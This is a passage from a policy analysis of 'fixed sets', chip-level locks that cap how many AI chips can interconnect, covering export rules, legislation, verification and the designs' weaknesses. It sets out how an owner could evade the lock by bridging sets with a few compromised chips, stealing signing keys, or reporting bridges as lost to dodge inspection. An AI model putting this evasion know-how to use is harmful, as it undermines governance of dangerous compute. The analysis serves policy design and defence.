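Manufacturers normally respond to such flaws with an update, but the owner of a fixed set would have no reason to install it. In CNAS's design, a security module blocks the chip until it has current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. Nobody could force an update this way on a permanent fixed set that needs no contact with an authority. Petrie and Aarne describe the same problem for any minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke, since nobody can repair a flaw in it without the user's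 cooperation.

Someone who stole the firmware signing key could sign a version that ignores the limiter and any list of approved peers that the chip's circuits don't check themselves. The key for re-pairing is less powerful if the chips have a fixed maximum set size. An employee or a government with access to either key could also misuse it.

Petrie and Aarne propose that chips accept an update only if enough of several named parties have signed it, so that one stolen key is not enough. Secret misuse would still be hard to rule out, because proving that nobody had signed another update would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key.

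Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks, because a weakness inserted during design, packaging or manufacture would affect a whole production run. Under a treaty, the restricted states might help design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a state could, for example, steer the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

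A thief could divert chips before they are paired, while their limiters are still off, but would need 72,000 of them to build a cluster of 72,000. Tampering with a few chips and returning them to the production line would be more efficient, since each would then join a set as an approved member.

### Linking intact sets

O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could act as bridges, carrying a training run's averaged gradients between groups whose other chips are intact, so the owner would not have to defeat every chip. This may be the most important weakness of fixed sets.

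The total cost of such an evasion is roughly

total cost = R + m × c

where R is the cost of developing the attack, m is the number of devices the attacker has to compromise, and c is the cost of compromising each one. Suppose an owner wants to join 72,000 chips. Under offline licensing, every chip needs its own licence, so m is 72,000. With fixed sets of 72, one bridge in each of the 1,000 sets could be enough, so m is 1,000. The other 71,000 chips would work normally, sending data at full speed to a peer on their list.

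One bridge per set could carry the traffic needed for training across sets. By the earlier estimates, local-update training across 1,000 sets needs 24 to 240 gigabits per second per set, and a standard data-centre link carries 400. With only ten sets, the link could handle even ordinary training of a dense model, which would need 96 gigabits per second.

The number of bridges depends on the number of sets, so if a manufacturer doubled the size of every set, an owner could link twice as many chips with the same number of bridges. Large sets, which are better for inference, are therefore also cheaper to link. Linking 72,000 chips would require 9,000 bridges with sets of eight, but only 563 with sets of 128.

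To match offline licensing's protection against device-by-device attacks, each chip in a 72-chip set would therefore have to cost 72 times as much to compromise as a licensed chip. This weakens Ansari's reassurance about laboratory attacks. Editing ten chips may be plausible even though editing 72,000 is not, and ten edited chips could act as bridges joining 720 chips. In 90 days, those 720 chips could perform 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A stolen signing key or a shared firmware flaw would defeat either mechanism on every chip, so offline licensing has no such advantage against those attacks.

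### Tamper protection and inspection

The original standard for FlexHEG, the enclosure-based design described earlier, was that nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the device permanently useless (*flex HEGs memo*, 2024). The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) likewise aimed for protection against states. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably compromise the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device was difficult to estimate. That cost is c in the formula, so nobody can yet calculate how much it would cost to link fixed sets.

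Designers can aim for two levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example by erasing keys or destroying the chip.

| Defence | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Estimate or limitation in the FlexHEG reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term with existing commercial features; needs research to resist states | Existing versions probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with physical access |
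| Tamper-responsive FlexHEG enclosure | Needs research | Depends on further progress in hardware security |
| Self-disablement | Off-switches in the chip need research | Several methods proposed, some requiring changes to the chip |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Tamper-evident enclosures possible in one to three years |

Secure enclosures already exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. They know of no public break of any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM product. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry the heat to its edge without giving an attacker a way in.

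In a tamper-responsive design, sensors might monitor a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls or radio waves inside it. If the readings changed, the device could erase its keys, blow fuses or release a damaging voltage from a capacitor. Researchers have also proposed nanothermite, a reactive powder that would burn the chip. The sensors would need a battery, including during shipping, because otherwise an attacker could tamper with the device while the power was off.

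In a fixed set, erasing a chip's private key may be enough of a response to tampering, because the chip's peers would then reject it and it could not serve as a bridge. That would be less drastic than destroying the chip, but a false alarm would still remove a chip from the set. At one false alarm per thousand chips a year, an owner of 72,000 chips would lose 72 a year. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip, but a single break-in would expose all the chips inside.

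Attestation would let an authority check the chips remotely, but an attacker who stole a chip's private key could sign a false report. O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of fixed sets as an open research question.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips for tampering. If an owner had compromised one chip in every set of 72, checking 215 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised chip, assuming that the check always reveals tampering. If the owner of 72,000 chips had linked only ten sets, by compromising one chip in each, inspectors would have to check about 18,600 chips for the same chance. Under offline licensing, all the chips in an illicit cluster would be compromised, so inspectors would need to check only one of them.

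The owner might also keep the compromised chips out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company could report a few devices as lost. At the 5 per cent replacement rate used earlier, about 3,600 of 72,000 chips would fail each year, and 1,000 missing bridges might not stand out among them. Inspectors would therefore need to account for broken chips as carefully as working ones.

Inspection does not require perfect hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, although people have reportedly defeated some older seals. Ansari also uses nuclear inspections as a model. He thinks tampering should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance does, and that a state that tampers should leave evidence for inspectors to find.

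### The comparison with digital rights management

Rohlf compares hardware controls on AI chips to digital rights management (DRM), which restricts copying of films and games. In both cases, a company gives customers a device and tries to stop them from using it in certain ways. He writes mainly about licences and usage meters, but the comparison also applies to fixed sets. He argues that the design would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value, because an adversary who has the chips would find and exploit any flaw. CNAS points to the iPhone's successful controls on unauthorised applications. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's security chip has largely resisted attack, but expects attackers to invest much more in defeating an export control than in unlocking a phone.

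In February 2021, NVIDIA released a gaming graphics card that roughly halved its speed when it detected mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The limit was meant to leave more cards for gamers. Within a month, NVIDIA accidentally published a test version of its driver software without the limit, and copies kept circulating after the company withdrew it. NVIDIA extended the limit to other cards, but mining programs gradually recovered some of the lost speed, and in May 2022 one program restored full speed on most of the affected cards.

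The limit partly held for a little over a year. Once a program could bypass it, any miner could download that program and unlock another card for almost nothing. But Ethereum stopped using mining only four months later, so the limit was at least partly effective for most of the time it mattered. A fixed set would have an easier technical task in one respect, because it only has to check a cryptographic identity, whereas NVIDIA's cards had to recognise a type of calculation, which programmers can disguise. However, the owner of a large AI cluster could spend far more on an attack than a typical miner could.

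The usual reply to the DRM comparison is that a lock can be useful even if it can be broken. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but also fear discovery, and those who don't care whether they are discovered. A company under domestic regulation would normally belong to one of the first two groups, since employees could report it and inspectors could visit. Such a company could still cheat. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes so that cars would pass emissions tests.

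Tamper evidence achieves nothing against a state that openly breaks an agreement, or a buyer in a country that inspectors cannot enter. In those cases, the lock can only make the chips slower and more expensive to exploit. If attackers took a year to find a bypass that worked on every chip, a chip useful at the frontier for three years would be unlocked for the last two. CNAS recommends trying such mechanisms in less risky countries first, and offering public prizes for finding vulnerabilities in existing chips.

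### Chips without the lock

The simplest way to avoid the lock is to use chips that don't have it. About 180 unlocked H100s are as fast as a 72-chip Blackwell set, and their owner can connect them to as many others as the network allows. Rohlf argues that the controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will take the easiest route to the compute. This seems too strong, since unlocked chips may be scarce or expensive.

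O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of unlocked chips grows with every year of delay. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips increases 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had the lock from a certain date and no old chips were retired, unlocked chips would still provide 43 per cent of the total after one year, 19 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three. Their number would not fall with their share, so someone might still gather enough of them for a large training run. Even when too slow to train frontier models, they could train smaller but still dangerous ones.

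Buyers could also get unlocked chips from manufacturers outside the scheme. NVIDIA designs most AI chips now in use, but AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei also design them. TSMC in Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, so a common requirement is easier to impose on American designers. China is trying to build an independent supply. The studies Ansari reviews disagree about its progress. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another reports that domestic chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. If Chinese manufacturers could supply enough competitive chips, buyers there could use those instead of defeating the lock.

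## Who would require fixed sets, and who would accept them?

No government is known to require fixed sets. The nearest precedent is a US export rule. From October 2022 to October 2023, whether a manufacturer could sell a chip to China without a licence depended partly on the speed of its links to other chips.

### The A800 and the H800

The export rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that reached two thresholds. One was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The other was a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, reached both.

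NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400. The H800 scored about 15,800 for computing power, more than three times the threshold, but needed no licence because its links were slow enough.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its transfer-rate test. Since then it has judged chips by their computing power and their computing power per unit of area. A chart in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* therefore shows the A100 and the A800 as a single point.

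Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days and reported results close to those of the leading Western models of late 2024. To save bandwidth, its engineers let each token use experts on no more than four servers, overlapped communication with computation, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 on V3.

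This is good evidence that a moderate cap on every chip's links does not prevent developers from training a strong model. It is much weaker evidence about fixed sets, because the 2022 rule slowed the links that a fixed set does not slow.

| Restriction | Links between neighbouring chips | Links between servers |
|---|---|---|
| None (H100) | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s per chip |
| 2022 rule, as NVIDIA met it with the H800 | 400 GB/s | 50 GB/s per chip |
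| Fixed set of eight, higher suggested limit | 900 GB/s | 1 GB/s for the set |
| Fixed set of eight, lower suggested limit | 900 GB/s | 1 Mb/s for the set |

DeepSeek could hardly have trained V3 in the same way on fixed sets of eight H800s. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters need 10.7 terabytes of memory during training, which would take 17 such sets. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have held 15 copies of the model, each with its layers split across 17 sets. To train on 14.8 trillion tokens in 57 days, each copy would have had to process 200,000 tokens per second. Each token passes from one set to the next as 7,168 16-bit numbers, so a set in the middle of the chain would have sent 2.9 gigabytes per second forwards, and the same amount of gradient data backwards. That is almost six times the higher suggested limit, without counting the updates that the copies would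 have to exchange. Compression would have helped, and so would larger sets, since V3 fits in a single Blackwell set of 72.

In that precedent, NVIDIA was willing to make a restricted version, and Chinese customers bought it because they could not get the unrestricted one. But NVIDIA designed the product to sit just under the threshold and left everything the rule did not measure as fast as before. If a rule allowed sets of up to 72 chips with up to 1 gigabyte per second of outside bandwidth, chipmakers would probably build sets at both limits, using the fastest chips on the market.

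### Easier exports in return for security features

The case for using fixed sets in export policy rests on a bargain in which a manufacturer adds a feature that makes its chips harder to misuse, and the government lets it sell more of them. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define features that would exempt exported hardware from any new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, goes further by supplying draft rule text.

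Burga wrote in early 2025, when American rules restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 countries. He argues that controls have to be this broad because smugglers can work through almost any country, but that broad controls push customers towards foreign suppliers and encourage companies to redesign their products without American parts. A control that depended on the chip's features could be strict with chips that are easy to misuse and lenient with the rest.

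Burga's draft amends an exception for small orders, which allowed a company in a partly restricted country to receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP, the bureau's current measure of computing power) per year without a licence. This is about 1,700 H100s, worth $42.5 million at the time. He would cut the limit to 3.2 million TPP, or 200 H100s, for companies in the countries he considers riskiest for diversion. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the old limit.

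A Blackwell GPU has a TPP of about 40,000, so a set of 72 has a TPP of 2.9 million. A company could therefore import one such set a year without the certificate and nine with it. Nine linked sets could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. If the nine were fixed sets with a slow enough outside link, the owner would have nine separate machines, each with a ninth of that capacity.

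Fixed sets would help most where companies pool their chips. Burga notes that smugglers can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, and the small-order exception had no limit per country. Twenty shell companies that imported nine sets each would have 180 sets, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if they could connect them freely.

Manufacturers would have a strong reason to apply for the certificate. At $25,000 per H100, the lower limit allows sales of $5 million a year to each customer. Even if the lock made the chips less attractive and the manufacturer had to sell them at 20 per cent off, it could earn $34 million from a customer who bought the full 1,700.

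Under Burga's draft, however, the manufacturer could get the same certificate without making fixed sets. Certified chips must resist tampering and have at least one of two kinds of feature. The first lets the exporter and the bureau check regularly that a chip has not moved to a forbidden country, for example by timing its replies to nearby servers. The second makes the chip much less useful for purposes such as training dual-use models, and fixed sets are one of Burga's examples. Location checks can use functions that advanced chips already have and do not restrict honest customers, so a manufacturer would almost certainly choose them. A government that wanted fixed sets would have to offer an extra reward for them, such as a higher limit.

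One argument for offering that reward is that a fixed set would restrict a training run wherever it took place. A location check, by contrast, cannot detect a company that keeps its chips in the permitted country and trains a model there for a forbidden customer.

The draft also calls for circumvention to be expensive, for example by making its cost proportional to the number of chips whose protection the attacker removes. A fixed set could meet this requirement and still offer less protection than the wording suggests, because an attacker could link two sets by compromising one chip in each.

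Burga would exclude China and Russia from the scheme because he thinks determined states could get around any of these mechanisms. He would allow certified chips to go only to allied or neutral countries that currently face restrictions. This fits the evidence on tamper protection, but it leaves out China, the main target of the American controls. The likely buyers of fixed sets would be companies in places such as India, Malaysia and Thailand.

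Burga also considers requiring the features on all exported chips, but rejects this because many of the features still need years of research and a mandate could force manufacturers to ship immature designs. With a voluntary certificate, the applicant has to prove that its mechanism works, which suits a bureau with few staff. Burga argues that if the mechanism failed, controls would be no looser than before, because certified chips would still have been subject to the old limit.

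He cites as a precedent a 2016 change that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. The large American cloud companies adopted the standard and advertised it. The comparison makes fixed sets look somewhat more appealing than they are, because customers like encryption for protecting their data, while nobody would choose a slower link for its own sake.

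### American law at the end of 2026

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule from the bureau removed the exception that Burga wanted to amend when it took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule deals with remote access, in which a customer rents computing power in somebody else's data centre. The bureau says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping the chips (BIS, 2026).

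The central provision requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold is about 750 H100s by TechCrunch's conversion, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This equals four Blackwell sets of 72. One Vera Rubin set has a TPP of about 10 million from its 8-bit speed alone, so two would exceed the threshold.

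Chips totalling 12 million TPP, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, can perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about 70 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of the old small-order limit.

The rule resembles a fixed set in one respect, because it takes account of how hardware is connected. Its threshold applies to the computing power that restricted customers can use at one site or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The bureau evidently wants to stop operators from dividing one large cluster into several small ones on paper.

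But the rule counts all the computing power at a site, whether or not the chips can exchange data quickly. A data centre that rented 100 fixed sets to a Chinese company would provide 288 million TPP, 24 times the threshold, even if no training run could use more than one set.

Fixed sets at different sites might also be counted together. Sending each inference request to whichever set is free is a way of balancing workloads, so the sites could count as linked even though they could not train a model together. The bureau would have to base the definition on link speed before fixed sets could help an operator stay under the threshold.

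The comment period may be an opportunity to ask for this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for industry to raise. The rule also exempts one harmless use. Data centres need no licence to run commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A similar exemption for inference would be easier to defend if the hardware could not do large training runs, although a fixed set would still allow reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

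WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill, still not law, to extend its powers to remote access. Fixed sets might avoid this problem, because a condition on the chip at the time of export would be closer to what the bureau has always done. Burga's paper relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the power to impose such a condition.

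The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Four of these five were on Burga's list of risky destinations, so a conditional exemption would now fit best here. At present, recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales each month. None of the law firms describes a condition that depends on what the chips can connect to.

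Congress has meanwhile focused on location. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The broad definition includes software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits. A fixed set would not qualify by itself, because it does not report its location.

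In early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved including it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would depend on a chip's performance, so a fixed set of Blackwell chips would apparently have no advantage over ordinary ones.

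According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are but would not let anyone disable those that end up where they shouldn't be. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the act, plans a more restrictive bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would verify its licence before connecting. This resembles offline licensing more than a fixed set, although it would need some of the same hardware as a fixed set.

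### Chipmakers

NVIDIA has publicly opposed controls built into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch or a back door would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages and in which researchers found flaws.

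This objection applies more to sets whose list of approved peers an authority can change than to a pairing burnt into fuses, which has no remote command for hackers to steal. But both designs put a restriction in the chip that its owner cannot remove, and NVIDIA objects to that too.

The industry's claims about feasibility deserve some caution. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the opposite. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is one politician's account of conversations with no written record,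 and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm it.

But NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster. In December 2025 it had presented its Fleet Intelligence software as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in. A year later, with the Act close to passing, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) would have to adopt the software if they were customers outside the United States. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for American government audits.

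A manufacturer that accepts tracking may not accept fixed sets. Tracking adds software without slowing the product, but a fixed set would restrict the connections between chips, which are part of what NVIDIA sells. Its newest designs depend on connecting more chips and more kinds of chip, and it also makes much of the network equipment that joins the racks. NVIDIA would also have to design, test and support a second product line for export, as it did with the A800 and H800. Those versions only needed slower links, whereas a fixed set would need a limiter on every connection leading out of the set and a pairing process at the factory.

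Manufacturers have an incentive to sell locked chips when the alternative is no sale. The H800 was worth making because the H100 was illegal to export to China without a licence. Manufacturers would have no such incentive to voluntarily lock chips that customers can already buy freely. This suggests that fixed sets would need strict export controls to be in place first, and that each relaxation of those controls would weaken the incentive.

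### Customers

A company that buys one rack to run a chatbot would lose very little, because it has no second rack to connect. A cloud provider would lose more. Suppose three customers each want to rent 48 chips. In an ordinary data centre, two racks of 72 can serve all three, with one customer's job spread across both. If each rack is a fixed set, no job can span two racks, so the provider needs three racks, 50 per cent more hardware. The 24 chips left over in each rack are useful only if smaller customers want to rent them.

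The provider would also have to turn away any job that needs more than 72 chips at full speed, including legitimate ones such as large scientific simulations. It could keep some unlocked racks for such jobs if the rules allowed. But it would have to predict demand for locked and unlocked racks separately, and it could not move chips between them if the prediction was wrong.

Companies that want to train large models would object most, since the lock is meant to prevent such training. Some would be in friendly countries. A European or Indian developer that could buy only fixed sets would depend permanently on models trained elsewhere, and its government might see this as an attempt to protect American companies from competition. That suspicion would be hard to answer because the export proposals would not lock the chips that American developers use at home.

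Such a developer might look for another supplier. Burga's main argument against broad controls is that they create room for foreign competitors, and a lock that customers disliked could do the same. The risk depends on whether competitors can make enough good chips. NVIDIA argues that diversion of American products is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, any controls on American chips would achieve less.

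Distrust could also drive buyers away. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. A fixed set would contain a declared control function, and a foreign government might reasonably wonder whether it also had undeclared ones. The seller could reduce this concern by publishing the limiter's design and letting the buyer's experts examine it, although neither step would prove that the finished chip matched the published design.

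### Agreements between states

Under an international agreement, states would restrict themselves and let the others check, whereas in export policy one country restricts what others can buy. Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss fixed sets for this purpose in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford. They conclude that if a country's fixed set could be implemented and verified, other states could be more confident that its maximum rate of training large systems was limited. They consider locks inside the chip and slow network equipment around it. The network equipment would need comprehensive monitoring because it is easy to reconfigure.

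Fixed sets have a political advantage over many verification methods. States worry that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets, and the most sensitive part of an AI data centre is the data and code on the chips. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector walking through a data centre can see little beyond the layout, the equipment and the connections. Those are enough to check a network-based fixed set, so nobody would have to disclose the model, the training data or the users' requests.

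Repairs would weaken this advantage. Harack and colleagues think an inspector might have to be present whenever technicians replace a chip, because opening a group of chips creates a chance to alter it. A data centre with 100,000 chips and a replacement rate of 5 per cent a year would need about 14 replacements a day. An operator could save them up for a weekly visit and replace around 96 chips at a time, but some sets would be short of chips for several days. Inspectors would in effect become permanent staff at large sites. Even with inspectors present, Harack and colleagues say, inspecting finished hardware cannot guard against a danger that needs only one modified device. Bridging two sets is close to being such a danger.

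Fixed sets have only a small place in their report, and the main reason seems to be its planning assumptions. To make their conclusions robust, the researchers assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, slow links offer little protection, and states have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. The researchers therefore prefer a system that checks the computations themselves. The chips record short cryptographic fingerprints of their work, and a neutral data centre later confirms that the work followed the rules without revealing it to the other side.

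That system is more ambitious than a fixed set. Harack and colleagues estimate that an emergency programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that broader and more reliable coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. A network-based fixed set might be ready sooner for some sites and could serve as an interim measure, with a low limit on the outside link, while states build a system that inspects the work directly.

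An agreement might also rely on monitoring in some places and fixed sets in others. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could keep major AI development in large, well-known data centres and allow only inference in smaller mobile ones, which armed forces could move in shipping containers. Detailed monitoring of the mobile units could reveal where they are. A sealed container with one fixed set would need less monitoring, since it could do little towards training a large model even if nobody observed what it was computing. Harack and colleagues call the container idea highly speculative and do not propose fixed sets for it.

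Fixed sets could also make it easier to share chips. A state that joined an agreement might receive chips in return, for example to run public services. According to Harack and colleagues, the main obstacle to sharing such resources is that the recipient cannot easily prove it will use them as promised. Fixed sets would partly replace that promise with a physical limit. The recipient could still run harmful models or fine-tune published ones, so the donor would have to accept those risks.

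States would also have to agree on whether the limit should be adjustable. The *flex HEGs memo* treats it as essential that decision-makers can change the rules without replacing the hardware, which a fixed set with permanent settings does not allow. But whoever can change the rules can also use them against a rival. A government that does not trust the other parties might accept a permanent limit of 72 chips but refuse a system in which a committee could later reduce the limit to eight.

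If every change needed signatures from both the owner's government and the other parties, nobody could tighten the limit by surprise. But either side could then veto a stricter limit, even when better training methods made one necessary.
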